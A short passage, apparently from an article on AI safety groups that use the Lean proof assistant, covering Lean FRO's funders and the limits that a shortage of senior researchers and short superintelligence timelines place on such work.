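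All of them benefit from other people's funding of Lean. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops it, has support from the Simons Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and Alex Gerko. Gerko gave $5 million to the nonprofit and another $5 million to a new initiative for Mathlib in 2025. In July 2026, Amazon gave the nonprofit its largest single donation up to that point. These funders mainly want better tools for mathematics and reliable software, but the same tools check proofs about agents.

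A shortage of experienced researchers may limit the work more than money does. Resolution's founders say there are too few such researchers to lead new groups, and admit their own hiring could make this worse. They don't currently plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring, though Gillen's team hopes to take on interns and junior researchers later. Time may be an even tighter limit. Gillen thinks his team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it.
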